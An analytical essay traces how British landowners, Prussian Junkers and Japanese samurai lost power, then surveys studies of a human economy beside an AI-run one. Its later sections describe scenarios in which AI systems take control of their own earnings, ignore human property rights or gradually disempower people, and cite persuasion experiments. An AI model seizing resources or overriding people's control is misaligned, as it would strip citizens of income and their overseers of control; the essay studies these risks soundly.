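In *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) distinguish between two kinds of political power. De jure power is what political institutions give a group, such as votes and seats. De facto power comes from wealth, weapons or the ability to organise. A group that loses de jure power has a reason to invest more in de facto power.

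Their main example is the American South. Former slaves gained the vote after the Civil War, but planters kept their large estates and cheap labour through violence, limits on workers' freedom to move and, eventually, disenfranchisement.

In their model, a small elite and a large body of citizens compete for control of the state every year. Suppose 100 landowners each spend 10 a year on bribes, party funds and armed men, giving them a total power of 1,000. The citizens' power depends on how well they happen to organise, and it exceeds 1,000 one year in five. Then the citizens gain the right to vote, which adds 500 to their power every year. Control of the state is worth as much to the landowners as before, so each now spends 15, and they still lose control only one year in five. Policy stays the same on average, but each landowner is 5 a year poorer.

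The offset is complete only if money buys as much influence in a democracy as it did before. If a secret ballot makes bribery less effective, for example, the citizens will win more often. When democracy gives citizens a moderate advantage, the elite may fight harder, because a single defeat would then weaken it in later years too, but a large enough advantage can make it give up. The elite also spends less when it has less to gain from controlling policy. *Elites and Institutional Persistence* (Robinson 2010) applies a similar theory to Liberia, South Africa and Germany as well as the United States.

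Landowners may have more reason to fight for political influence as farming declines, because cheap foreign grain makes a tariff more valuable to them. But they also have less money to spend on politics.

### Britain's landowners

British landowners' share of political office fell much later than farming's share of the economy. Mathias's *Agriculture 1815–1914* puts farming at about a third of national income in 1801, 20 per cent in 1851 and 6 to 7 per cent in 1901. In the 1870s about 7,500 families owned four-fifths of the land in the British Isles, according to a New York Review of Books review of David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* (1990).

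| Period | Farming's share of national income | Landowners in high office |
|---|---|---|
| 1830–68 | 20% in 1851 | 68 of 103 Cabinet members were major landowners |
| 1880 | about 10% | 394 of 652 MPs came from the nobility or gentry |
| Between the world wars | about 4% | barely a tenth of MPs came from landed families |

Wider voting rights do not explain well when the aristocracy's political role declined. The Second Reform Act of 1867 roughly doubled the electorate by giving the vote to many urban workers, but *Franchise Extension and the British Aristocracy* (Berlinski, Dewan and Van Coppenolle, 2014) finds that the Act had no causal effect on that role.

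However, landowners' seats in Parliament did not always protect their farms from foreign competition. The Corn Laws had taxed imported grain since 1815, which kept bread prices and rents high. In 1846 the prime minister, Robert Peel, persuaded a Parliament full of landowners to repeal them. Manufacturers had campaigned for repeal for years, and the failure of the Irish potato crop made it urgent. Peel also thought landowners' political position would be safer if they accepted repeal. About two-thirds of his own MPs voted against him, and the bill passed with opposition votes.

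Repeal of the Corn Laws did little damage to rents for thirty years, because foreign grain was still expensive to transport. Then railways reached the American prairies, cheap wheat arrived in Britain during a run of bad harvests, and land values collapsed. Landed families still held most of the seats in the Commons in 1880, but Parliament did not bring back the tariff, so judged by policy they were weaker than their majority suggests. Urban voters wanted cheap bread, and some of the greatest landowners drew their rents from London property rather than farmland.

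They could still block laws in the House of Lords, and did so repeatedly after the Liberals won the 1906 election. In 1909 the chancellor, David Lloyd George, proposed a supertax and new taxes on land to pay for warships and old-age pensions. The Lords rejected the whole budget, which was unheard of. The Liberals stayed in office after two elections in 1910, and the king agreed to create hundreds of new peers if the Lords would not accept a limit on their powers. In August 1911 the Lords passed the Parliament Act by 131 votes to 114. The act ended their veto over taxation and reduced their veto over most other laws to a delay of about two years.

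The Lords' veto had always depended on the king not creating enough peers to outvote them. In 1911 they had no other force to fall back on, although their sons served as officers in the army. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books thinks they gave in quietly partly because they could keep their seats in the House, which was still an agreeable club.

### Did they lose power or join the new elite?

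Cannadine argues that the landed class lost its wealth, status and power together from about 1880. In a review for the London Review of Books, the historian Lawrence Stone accepted the overall picture but complained that Cannadine's book contained thousands of figures about individuals and almost no statistics. For example, Cannadine describes the First World War as a slaughter of the aristocracy's sons, but four-fifths of those who served came home.

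*Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022) tracks hereditary peers' wealth using the official valuations of their estates at death. Their average wealth did not fall during the farm depression, either in absolute terms or relative to other people's. Serious decline began only with the Second World War. On these figures, the peers lost their veto about thirty years before their wealth began to decline seriously, so poverty cannot have caused that loss of power.

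The valuations are limited evidence for this. They leave out property held in family settlements, which included a great deal of land, so they may miss much of the fall in land values. They also cover only peers, and Stone thought most of the smaller squires were finished, financially and politically, by the 1920s.

Some of the wealth was also new, because governments gave peerages to businessmen much richer than the old landed peers. This hid a decline between the wars. Old families were meanwhile moving into business. Eight leading families married into the Barings, a banking dynasty, and company promoters put peers on their boards to look respectable. About a tenth of aristocrats' brides between 1870 and 1914 were American, though most of these women were not especially rich.

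Historians also disagree about who took the landowners' place. Cannadine often suggests that self-made plutocrats did. Stone thought this was true until about 1925, but that the professional middle classes were the more likely successors after that. He admitted that nobody fully knew.

Many landed families evidently stayed rich and well connected. But a duke's grandson on the board of a bank gets his influence from the bank. Landowners could not protect their interests as a group, failing to get a grain tariff in the 1880s or stop the land taxes of 1909, so it makes more sense to say that some of them joined the new elite than that landowners kept power.

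### Prussia's landowners and the three-class vote

Prussia was by far the largest state in the German Empire. Its landed nobles, the Junkers, owned large estates in the east and held many senior posts in the army and civil service. They also benefited from an electoral system that the government had designed in 1849 to produce conservative majorities.

Almost every man over 24 could vote for the lower house of the Prussian parliament, but officials sorted voters into three classes by the taxes they paid. Suppose one man in a district pays 300 marks in tax, ten men pay 30 each and a hundred pay 3 each. Each group pays a third of the total, so each chooses a third of the electors, who choose the member of parliament. The rich man's vote is worth a hundred poor men's votes. In 1888 the first class contained 3.6 per cent of voters on average and the third class 85.6 per cent. People voted by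 a show of hands, so employers could see how their farm labourers voted.

Germany's national parliament, the Reichstag, used equal male suffrage and a secret ballot. In the January 1912 election the Social Democrats won 34.8 per cent of the vote and became its largest party, but they held only 6 of the 437 seats in the Prussian lower house.

That May, the Prussian house voted 188 to 158 against abolishing the three-class system. Ziblatt (2008), in *Does Landholding Inequality Block Democratization?*, points out that 47 members walked out as their parties voted for the reform. If they had stayed and supported it, it would have passed by 205 to 188, though the upper house and the king could still have stopped it.

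Ziblatt matched these votes to a census of farms to find out whether landowners were responsible. With a district's other features held at their average, the predicted chance that its member would support reform fell from over 90 per cent where land was most equally divided to about 10 per cent where it was least equally divided. Income inequality made no significant difference. But land inequality had almost no effect across the middle 60 per cent of districts, and a straight line fitted to the data shows no statistically significant effect.

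Prussian politicians' own careers also affected how they voted on reform. They could compare Prussian and Reichstag results for nearly the same territory, so they knew how many votes their party would gain or lose under equal suffrage. Members whose parties had the most to lose had an 8 per cent chance of supporting reform, against 54 per cent for those whose parties had the most to gain. British politicians in 1867 knew much less about how a wider franchise would affect them, which may have made it easier to vote for.

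The three-class system also served industrialists. In *The Political Economy of the Prussian Three-Class Franchise*, Becker and Hornung (2020) analysed 329 recorded votes between 1867 and 1903 and found that members from districts with more unequal voting power supported more liberal, pro-business policies, especially where there were many large firms. As industrialists grew rich, they paid more tax and pushed landowners out of the top voting classes. Districts with very unequal landownership still elected more conservative members, who in 1891 tended to support an income tax that fell mainly on industrialists. Because voting power depended on taxes paid, the tax should also have increased the industrialists' voting power.

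Landowners won more protection for grain than their British counterparts did. In 1879 they allied with iron and steel makers, who wanted tariffs of their own, and the Reichstag taxed imported wheat and rye at 10 marks a tonne. By 1887 the rate was 50 marks, roughly a third of the world price of wheat. A later chancellor cut it to 35 marks, but landowners organised a mass farmers' league in protest, and from 1906 the duty on wheat was 55 marks. The Reichstag's outdated constituencies favoured the countryside, and many small farmers also wanted protection, as they do in rich democracies today. The three-class vote cannot be the direct cause of the tariffs, since the Reichstag had equal suffrage.

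The contrast with Britain is partly due to German farming having declined less. It still produced nearly a quarter of national output in 1913.

Scholars have long blamed the Junkers for Germany's failure to become a parliamentary democracy, but Ziblatt quotes one who thought this "remains to be demonstrated". The 1912 vote partly supports the traditional view, since no member of the Conservative Party, the Junkers' main party, voted for reform. But the 47 members who walked out came almost entirely from the Catholic Centre Party and the National Liberals, and the reform could have passed the lower house without any Conservative votes.

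The Junkers' hold on the army was also weakening. Nobles made up about 65 per cent of Prussian officers in 1860 and 30 per cent in 1913, though they still held about half of the highest ranks. Defeat in the First World War brought a revolution in November 1918, and the new government ended the three-class vote at once. The Junkers kept their land and state aid. They lost most of their estates only after 1945, when the Soviet occupation authorities broke up large landholdings in eastern Germany, and Poland and the Soviet Union took over the territory farther east.

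### The samurai

Japan's samurai were a hereditary class of warriors and officials who, with their families, made up about 6 per cent of the population. Most owned no farmland. For over two centuries they lived in castle towns on rice stipends from their lords.

Samurai from a few western domains overthrew the shogun, Japan's military ruler, in 1868 and set up a new government under the emperor. In 1871 this government abolished the domains, with about 10,000 samurai troops on hand in case the lords resisted. It then had to pay the samurai's stipends itself, which took roughly a third of its revenue. In 1873 it introduced conscription, which ended the samurai's monopoly on military service, and a new land tax paid in cash. These reforms gave it soldiers and revenue that did not depend on the samurai. In 1876 it banned most samurai from wearing swords in public and converted all the remaining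 stipends into government bonds.

The bonds replaced a larger share of income for poor samurai than for great lords. A samurai with a stipend worth 20 yen a year got a bond for fourteen times that amount at 7 per cent, which paid 19.6 yen a year. A great lord with 70,000 yen a year got a bond for five times that amount at 5 per cent, which paid only 17,500 yen a year but left him with capital of 350,000 yen. But the government and the domains had already cut many stipends sharply. The interest was also fixed in money, whereas the old stipends had been fixed in rice, and the price of rice roughly doubled between 1877 and 1880. Many samurai sold their bonds or lost the money in business.

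In early 1877, samurai in Satsuma, one of the domains that had led the revolution, rebelled under Saigō Takamori, a former leader of the new government. They had rifles and some artillery but ran short of ammunition, while the government could keep sending men and supplies by steamship. The government fielded about twice as many troops, including former samurai as well as conscripts, and crushed the revolt by September. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) simplifies a little when it describes the samurai as the world's most skilled swordsmen, who were no match for conscripted peasants with rifles and artillery.

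A government run largely by samurai therefore ended the samurai class's privileges. Men such as Itō Hirobumi, who became Japan's first prime minister in 1885, didn't need the stipends because they controlled the state. Ordinary samurai depended on the stipends, which the government could end once it had other soldiers. They were in a much weaker position than the Junkers, who owned their estates and would have kept their rents even if the government had stopped paying them salaries.

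From 1874, some former samurai instead led a campaign for an elected parliament, which first met in 1890. But only men who paid at least 15 yen a year in national taxes, about 1 per cent of the population, could vote for its lower house. Most of these voters were rural landowners, and most former samurai did not qualify.

The great lords had done much better. They put their bonds into a new bank, which lent the government 15 million yen to fight the 1877 revolt. In 1884 the government made them peers, and from 1890 they had seats in the upper house, some by right and others by election among themselves. They kept these seats until 1947, when a new constitution, drafted under American occupation, abolished the peerage.

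## What do current studies expect of a human-run economy beside an AI-run one?

By late 2026 AI could do a good deal of paid work but was far from running the economy. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published that November, Anthropic reported that its Fable model scored 41.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, which measures the share of real freelance projects an AI agent completes at least as well as a human professional. The best agent a year earlier had scored 2.5 per cent. Employees' pay and benefits still made up 49.6 per cent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, though International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929.

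Most economists studying what might come next ask only who would earn the income and what work would be left. A smaller group of researchers, including Carvalho, Kulveit and colleagues, and some of their critics, also asks who would have political power.

### Lewis's model with machine labour

We can add machines to the earlier numerical example of Lewis's model to see what changes when employers can do without people. Neither Lewis nor any of the studies below makes this calculation. In the example, the L-th worker adds 330 − L to output. People can live on 100 in the traditional sector, so firms pay a wage of 130, hire 200 workers and earn a surplus of 20,000.

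Now suppose a machine can do one worker's job at a cost of 60. Firms add machines until the last one adds 60 to output, which gives 270 machines and a surplus of ½ × 270², or 36,450. They employ no people, because nobody will leave home for less than 130. The 200 former workers go back to living on 100, or on less if the same farms must feed more people.

If the owners reinvest and raise the marginal product to 380 − L, firms use 320 machines and the surplus grows to 51,200. Firms can always build more machines instead of bidding for scarce workers, so the economy never reaches a turning point.

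| Subsistence earnings | Surplus with human workers | Surplus with machines |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | about 25,500 | 36,450 |
| 100 | 20,000 | 36,450 |
| 150 | about 9,100 | 36,450 |

The surplus no longer depends on what people earn outside the modern sector. Lewis's planters lost money when peasants became more productive, but the owners of these machines don't, so they have no motive to keep those earnings low. They also don't need people's labour, so people lose whatever leverage it gave them. This holds as long as people cost more than machines. People would be worth hiring again only if someone pushed subsistence earnings below about 46, a threshold that falls as machines get cheaper.

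The two economies would still compete for land and energy. If taking farmland for power stations cut the cost of a machine from 60 to 50, the surplus would rise to 39,200. The owners would gain 2,750 from the land and nothing from the farmers' poverty. The farmers' position would therefore be closer to that of the Cherokee than to that of South Africa's migrant miners.

The example assumes that somebody can pay for all these machines. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines when automation earns enough to finance its own growth, which it treats as separate from whether people still have jobs. If automation depends on workers' savings at first, workers can withhold savings as well as labour, but the savings matter only until automation can finance itself.

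### Who would earn the income?

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe a dual economy of people and AI. Their production function is

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

where Y is output, K is physical capital (including computers and robots), H is human cognitive work, and G combines human and AI work into a single supply of instructions. Hardware and instructions are complements: a robot is useless without instructions, and instructions are useless without something to carry them out. As long as some essential tasks need a person, human work stays scarce and keeps a substantial share of income. Once AI can do every essential task, hardware becomes the bottleneck instead.

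A simple version of the function, with invented numbers, shows how sharply income could shift. Output is the harmonic mean of hardware and instructions. At first there are 100 units of each, and people supply all the instructions. Output is 100, and workers and hardware owners get 50 each. AI then adds 800 units of instructions that are perfect substitutes for human ones, while hardware stays at 100 units.

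| Income of | People only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware owners | 50 | 162 |
| Human workers | 50 | 2 |
| Owners of AI software | 0 | 16 |
| Total output | 100 | 180 |

Growiec and colleagues expect hardware's share of income to approach 100% in the long run, and the shares of human work and AI software to approach zero. They therefore recommend giving everyone a stake in physical capital, or taxing it to pay for a universal basic income. A tax on the use of AI models would help only for a while, because the models would become too abundant to earn much.

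So far people have owned everything. In the dual economy, AI systems start to control their own earnings, either because managers let them in order to keep up with competitors or because the systems take control. If the AI systems respect people's property, they and people both keep accumulating hardware. The AI economy grows much faster, so the AI-owned share of capital approaches 100%. The human economy continues beside it, but its share of the total approaches zero.

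Inequality among people may then fall, after an initial rise. Suppose one person gets 90 from shares and 10 from wages, and another gets only 10 from wages. If AI systems take nine-tenths of the income from shares, the first person's income falls from 100 to 19 while the second's stays at 10, so they are more equal only because the richer one has lost income. The effect also depends on people having wages or some other income besides shares. If they all lived on shares and all lost nine-tenths, they would be as unequal as before. In these equations, a country's people are affected the same way whether foreigners or AI systems take the profits, so an AI-owned sector would resemble a foreign-owned enclave.

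The arrangement might not last. The two economies could come into conflict over energy, land or minerals. Sufficiently capable AI systems might also ignore human property rights and set people's incomes at any level, possibly zero. Growiec and colleagues leave that outcome out of their policy analysis because no tax or dividend would then matter.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by Larsen and colleagues, proposes a way to keep the boundary under human control. Governments would confine AI-enabled industry to special economic zones, cap the number of robots and computers, auction permits to build them, and pay the revenue to citizens as a dividend. China's experience suggests that this depends heavily on governments continuing to want the boundary. The Chinese government let Shenzhen's rules spread to the rest of the country once those rules proved profitable.

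Growiec and colleagues compare how policies affect income, but they don't examine people's power to obtain or defend those policies. They do remark that capital owners would have an incentive to lobby for a basic income that grew more slowly than profits. Alaska's legislators have already held the state's oil dividend far below the amount set by the formula in state law.

### Would customers still want people?

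The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects a growing part of the economy to consist of work that customers value because a person does it. Imas calls this the relational sector, which includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare, hospitality and crafts. Starbucks, for example, automated more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per shop.

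The argument starts from the decline of farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent now. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75 per cent of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes rather than to changes in relative prices. If AI makes manufactured goods and routine services very cheap, people will again have money to spend on other things. Rich households already favour relational services. In 2022 the top fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, and the ratio was higher for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

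In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints that differed in how much AI had contributed to them. Bidders valued a human-made print 44 per cent more when it was the only copy than when there were many. For AI-made prints the difference was 21 per cent, perhaps because people felt that a machine could always make another. This is good evidence about art, but it may not apply to services such as nursing, because patients probably do not choose a nurse for exclusivity.

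Philip Trammell, another economist, objected in a comment on the essay that today's billionaires may be a poor guide to how ordinary people will spend when they are equally rich. In the Dark Ages, the rich also spent more than the poor on human performers. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet performers' share of spending is close to zero because inventors kept creating new things to buy. Imas had already argued that most households in the past were too poor to pay extra for handmade goods, and had pointed out that care, education, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans. But machines have so far been unable to do most of that work, so these jobs do not show that people would prefer a human to an equally good machine.

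Imas's claim is modest. It applies mainly to rich countries and allows labour's share of income to fall. It also concerns spending and jobs, which would not necessarily give people political voice. Lewis used domestic servants in Barbados as an example of surplus labour, although their employers wanted a person to do the work.

The rich could again have a motive to keep people poor. A rich family that wants a human tutor has to offer more than the tutor would have without the job, so it would pay less if the basic income were lower, much as Lewis's planters paid less when workers' own farms produced little.

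Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect another kind of human work to stay valuable: checking what AI agents have done and taking responsibility for it. These checkers would have leverage as long as firms could not operate safely without them. But their numbers may shrink, because AI takes over the junior jobs in which people used to become experts, and experts' records help train AI to replace them. A firm may also skip the checks, since it gains from moving faster while others bear much of the risk. Catalini and colleagues warn that this could lead to a "Hollow Economy" with enormous measured output and declining human control.

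### Carvalho's parallel economy

Carvalho describes a more political route to a parallel economy, and presents it as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility. In this scenario, the American government wants faster growth and fears falling behind China, so it exempts AI companies from restrictions on land use, energy and data, much as governments exempt companies in special economic zones. It then helps finance them, limits competition and guards their secrets, because their models could help design weapons.

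With cheap capital and light regulation, these companies buy land, energy suppliers and other businesses. They can also raise their prices once a customer has dismissed its staff and reorganised around AI. The old economy keeps its labour and environmental laws, but they cover a shrinking share of what people buy and sell.

The companies would then have the power to withhold work. Carvalho thinks they could cut off a firm, or impose the equivalent of a national strike on another country, by denying access to their AI. Cheap AI that anyone could run would remove much of this power, but the rich would still no longer depend on other people's work, which Carvalho considers the main danger.

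European elites accepted wider voting rights and welfare states partly because they feared riots and strikes. Even a feudal lord needed peasants, a steward and a blacksmith. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and converts it to make robots, which then grow the family's food and run its household. The family no longer has to hire anyone or sell anything, so the government has few transactions to tax. The family also has no material interest in whether other people are healthy or educated.

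Carvalho sees the effect of colonialism on Indigenous societies as the closest precedent. Colonial governments took land and children and attacked religious and communal life, and many communities lost the ability to carry on practices that had lasted for thousands of years. AI might destroy skills without any such policy. When DeepMind's AlphaCode went from matching the median entrant in programming contests to beating 85 per cent of entrants, school students had less reason to learn to code. If fewer of them learn, AI can replace more of the next generation without improving, and younger children have fewer skilled adults to copy. The colonial precedent supports the claim that a society can lose skills, but gives much weaker support to the claim that competition alone would destroy them.

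One of Carvalho's remedies is to choose some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens did for many offices. This would give ordinary people formal representation that money could not easily buy. But if elites did not need other people, it is unclear why they would obey an assembly that took their wealth.

### Losing influence in several areas at once

Kulveit and colleagues do not need to assume that anyone seizes power. People influence the economy by working and spending, culture by deciding what to make and pass on, and the state by voting, paying taxes and serving in its armies. They can often use one kind of influence to protect another. For example, if an industry does harm, journalists report it, voters complain and the government regulates it.

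This becomes harder if AI takes over in all three areas. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies is reluctant to restrict them, and the companies can afford more lobbying. AI systems also produce much of what voters read and watch, so voters may come to see the arrangement as normal. Each loss then makes the others harder to reverse, even if every step looked sensible to those who took it.

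David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, said in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that he expects politicians to promise to protect human jobs and to fail repeatedly, because competition leaves them no practical way to slow automation. People living on a basic income would also compete over a fixed sum, so each group would have a reason to argue that others deserved less.

Wiblin pointed out a tension in this account, since people without jobs would have more time than ever to protest. In South Africa's homelands and in El Alto, people whose labour employers could easily replace made their countries hard to govern. Duvenaud answered that governments would restrict protest for this reason, and could do so more easily once they no longer needed people to travel freely to work.

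*Position* (2026) argues for taxing AI use. It compares governments that depend on AI revenue to oil states, and argues that they should introduce the tax before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The paper is wrong to suggest that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty; the Gulf states are better examples of people living comfortably on money they do not control. The proposed tax would also increase governments' dependence on AI revenue, which is the source of the problem.

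### What if people still own the machines?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument. It argues that people would lose their wages, but shareholders would keep their shares. If AI systems earned nothing, all income would go to human owners. If they earned wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because companies can easily make more of them, and governments could tax anything above that cost at more than 50 per cent. *How to Count AIs* adds that such a tax might do less economic damage than taxing people, since an AI system may not work less when its pay falls.

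Human owners would also have the money to decide which cultural products succeeded, whoever made them. AI that reliably served its users would warn them when they were about to lose control. Perhaps a few dozen people in the leading countries and companies would need to reach an agreement, with truthful AI advisers to help them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* therefore estimates that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims.

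This is a strong reply to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it should give most people little reassurance. Under this argument, only a small fraction of people own much capital, and governments would have less reason to serve the rest. A nurse in a subsidised hospital would have no more political voice if a few dozen people set the subsidy than if AI systems did.

Duvenaud doubts that even the owners would be safe, and cites the English aristocracy, which owned the land but mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. He thinks the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. Valuations of peers' estates suggest that their wealth held up better than he implies. But the peers lost their veto in Parliament while they were still rich, which supports his broader point that owning wealth does not guarantee control. He admits that people might go on collecting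 a small share of AI's output forever, but he foresees danger later, when land or energy becomes scarce and whoever runs the economy sees a family living on one acre as wasteful.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests leaving most work on the problem until later, when people will understand the process better because it has begun and will have more capable AI to help them. That would be sensible if voters kept their influence in the meantime, but if Kulveit and colleagues are right, the process would by then have weakened voters' ability to reverse it.

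## Where do the historical precedents fail for AI-run economies?

Every modern sector in the historical cases depended on some group of people. Georgia's cotton planters did not need the Cherokee, but they needed enslaved labourers, and Gulf rulers who can do without their citizens' taxes still need soldiers and clerks. An AI-run economy might need nobody, which would put the people outside it in a worse position than any of these groups. But citizens of today's democracies have votes, courts and property, which most colonised peoples and Soviet peasants lacked.

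### Workers, soldiers and officials

If AI replaces nearly all labour, the hopeful precedents fail most clearly, since workers in those cases won gains because employers could not easily replace them. South Africa's black factory workers are the main example, and England's villagers after the Black Death are another. Some of the grim precedents fail too, because governments in Java, southern Africa and the Soviet Union coerced people to get their labour or their harvest, and nobody would have a reason to force people to do work that machines do better.

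Soldiers and officials matter because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, even totalitarian governments need people to staff their security forces, and these people can refuse orders. A government also has to avoid doing too much harm to the population it recruits them from.

Autonomous weapons could make an illegal order easier to carry out by reducing the number of military units that must obey it. If ten units are needed and each independently has a 20 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all ten obey is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If autonomous weapons let two units do the same job, the chance rises to 64 per cent. The difference would be smaller with real soldiers, who watch what other soldiers do. Designers could also build AI systems that refuse illegal orders. But every copy of a system would probably respond in the same way, so whoever could change its instructions could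 make all the copies obey at once.

Governments are a long way from running without officials. In October 2026 the Dutch government announced that it would use AI to help cut 25,000 civil service jobs, about 15 per cent of the total, and save €3.5 billion a year from 2035. The Straits Times' *Can AI replace government jobs?* (2026) calls this perhaps the most ambitious plan of its kind. Some ministries and agencies could lose up to 60 per cent of their staff, but the plan exempts the police and the armed forces, whose refusal to cooperate would matter most in a crisis. The plan may also fail, since governments have often hired more people after cuts. France's government has said it will not accept AI that replaces civil servants.

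Officials can also lose control of decisions without losing their jobs. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports that an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture believed the department no longer had enough staff to supervise each AI task. He wanted AI agents with minimal privileges to do the work and report back. An adviser at the US border agency still wanted people in the loop.

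### Policing and protest

People in South Africa's homelands and in El Alto gained political influence through unrest. These precedents apply less to an AI-run economy if AI helps governments predict protests and stop them early.

China has gone furthest in this direction. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of AI through surveillance, policing, courts and prisons. StratNews Global's summary of the findings lists predictive policing and vast networks of biometric surveillance, which identify people by their faces or other physical features. China also exports such tools, according to CIVICUS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026).

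Democratic governments also use surveillance against dissent, as Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology* describes. Freedom House still rates the internet in the United States as free, but the country's score has dropped substantially over the years. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) gives federal mass surveillance of online activists as one reason. The US immigration agency is reportedly compiling dossiers on protesters in a database from the software company Palantir (Chen, 2026, *ICE is reportedly using a Palantir database to compile dossiers on protestors*). Without AI, a government needs a great many people to write and read such files, as East Germany did.

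Revolts still succeed in some places. Freedom House's *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (2026) finds strong improvements in internet freedom where repressive leaders have fallen, as in Bangladesh, where student-led protests forced out the prime minister in 2024. But in Iran, the authorities brutally put down a protest movement in January 2026 and have imposed the longest nationwide internet shutdown that Freedom House has recorded. A shutdown also cuts off businesses and the government's own supporters. With good enough AI surveillance, a government might be able to pick out the organisers and leave everyone else online.

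### Persuasion and organising

Farmers in Japan, Europe and India kept political influence through organisation and public sympathy after most of the economy had stopped depending on them. AI might be better than people at organising and at winning public sympathy.

Carvalho argues that AI companies could spend heavily on persuading citizens to accept their authority, while virtual worlds distract people from politics. He presents this as a possibility and doesn't test it. Experiments support a narrower claim. In 2025, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported on nearly 77,000 British adults who had discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training and instructing the models to be persuasive made them considerably better at changing people's minds, but also less accurate. However, the volunteers had agreed to the conversation and heard no one argue against the model, whereas in an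 election the other side can use AI too.

Easier organising should help large, scattered groups most, since by Olson's reasoning they find it hardest to act together. The Gold Coast's cocoa farmers needed chiefs to coordinate their boycott, and AI assistants could now do some of that work for almost any group. This advantage would shrink if AI-run firms could lobby every legislator without limit.

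Money from the AI industry had little visible effect on the American elections of November 2026. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that a network of campaign groups linked to Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, spent millions with little result. Inside Climate News' *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers* reports that earlier in the year, a Republican legislator in Michigan who opposes data centres kept his seat despite nearly $300,000 of opposing spending by groups with ties to a power company. These results are better evidence about campaign money than about AI persuasion, because voters can recognise an advertisement but may not recognise persuasion by an AI.

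### Years instead of generations

British farming took half a century to lose about two-thirds of its share of national income, and the country held twelve general elections in that time. If AI brought a change of that size to the United States in eight years, voters would choose a president only two or three times. They would have fewer chances to correct a mistake and less time to find another source of leverage. Britain's landowners are therefore a weak guide to a fast transition, and Japan's samurai, who lost their privileges within about a decade, are a better one.

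A fast change could also be easier to resist. People may not notice a slow loss of influence, or may die before it matters to them, but a sudden one would affect voters who still had their unions, parties and rights. Opposition to data centres went from local disputes to a national election issue in roughly a year. Governments may also delay the change. Even the ambitious Dutch plan would take nine years to produce its full savings.

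### Land, energy and the data-centre votes

An enclave can leave its neighbours alone if it needs nothing they have. But AI needs land, electricity and raw materials, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that people might struggle to afford these even while the economy as a whole grew richer. If an AI company can earn more from electricity than households can pay for it, the company will outbid them. The Cherokee, who lost land that settlers wanted, are therefore a closer precedent than a remote gas platform.

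But the Cherokee had no votes in Congress, whereas people who live near proposed data centres can vote, and in 2026 some of them voted to restrict or ban the centres. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed the country's first referendum to restrict future data centres, by about two to one (Katzenberger 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum*). Monterey Park, California, then banned them by 10,321 votes to 1,362 (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*).

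On 3 November, voters in ten states sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, removed its mayor and two city commissioners for backing the project. In a national exit poll, 76 per cent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. Voters were angry about electricity bills and pollution, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026).

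The effects reached state governments too. Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas after calling for a moratorium on data centres until the state passes laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. Greg Abbott, the governor she defeated, had told the state's environmental regulator in September to halt permits. In Georgia, Democrats won control of the commission that regulates power companies for the first time since 1996, after a campaign in which data centres' effect on electricity bills was a major issue. Voters choose governors for many reasons, so the Texas result is weaker evidence than the local measures.

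These votes show that Americans can still constrain AI's expansion. Data centres need land, permits and grid connections, so those who control these have leverage over a very rich industry. Alaska Natives had similar leverage in 1971, when their land claims held up an oil pipeline.

This leverage has limits. A company that loses in one town can try another. Goldman Sachs estimates that the states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 per cent of planned American capacity, which leaves more than half elsewhere, and companies can also build abroad. A town that keeps out a data centre still cannot stop local firms from replacing their staff with AI that runs in another state. Its veto covers only the data centre, much as that of Bolivia's traders covered only fuel prices.

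Voters in 2026 also still had jobs, paid taxes and served in the army. The results therefore do not test the central claim of Kulveit and colleagues, which is about how governments would treat people whose labor, taxes and military service they no longer needed.

### What people start with

The Javanese, the Africans in the reserves and the Cherokee faced armies they did not control. An AI-run economy could develop inside a democracy without conquest or racial exclusion, so these cases probably overstate the danger for citizens of democracies. Norwegians, Alaskans and farmers in rich countries are closer comparisons.

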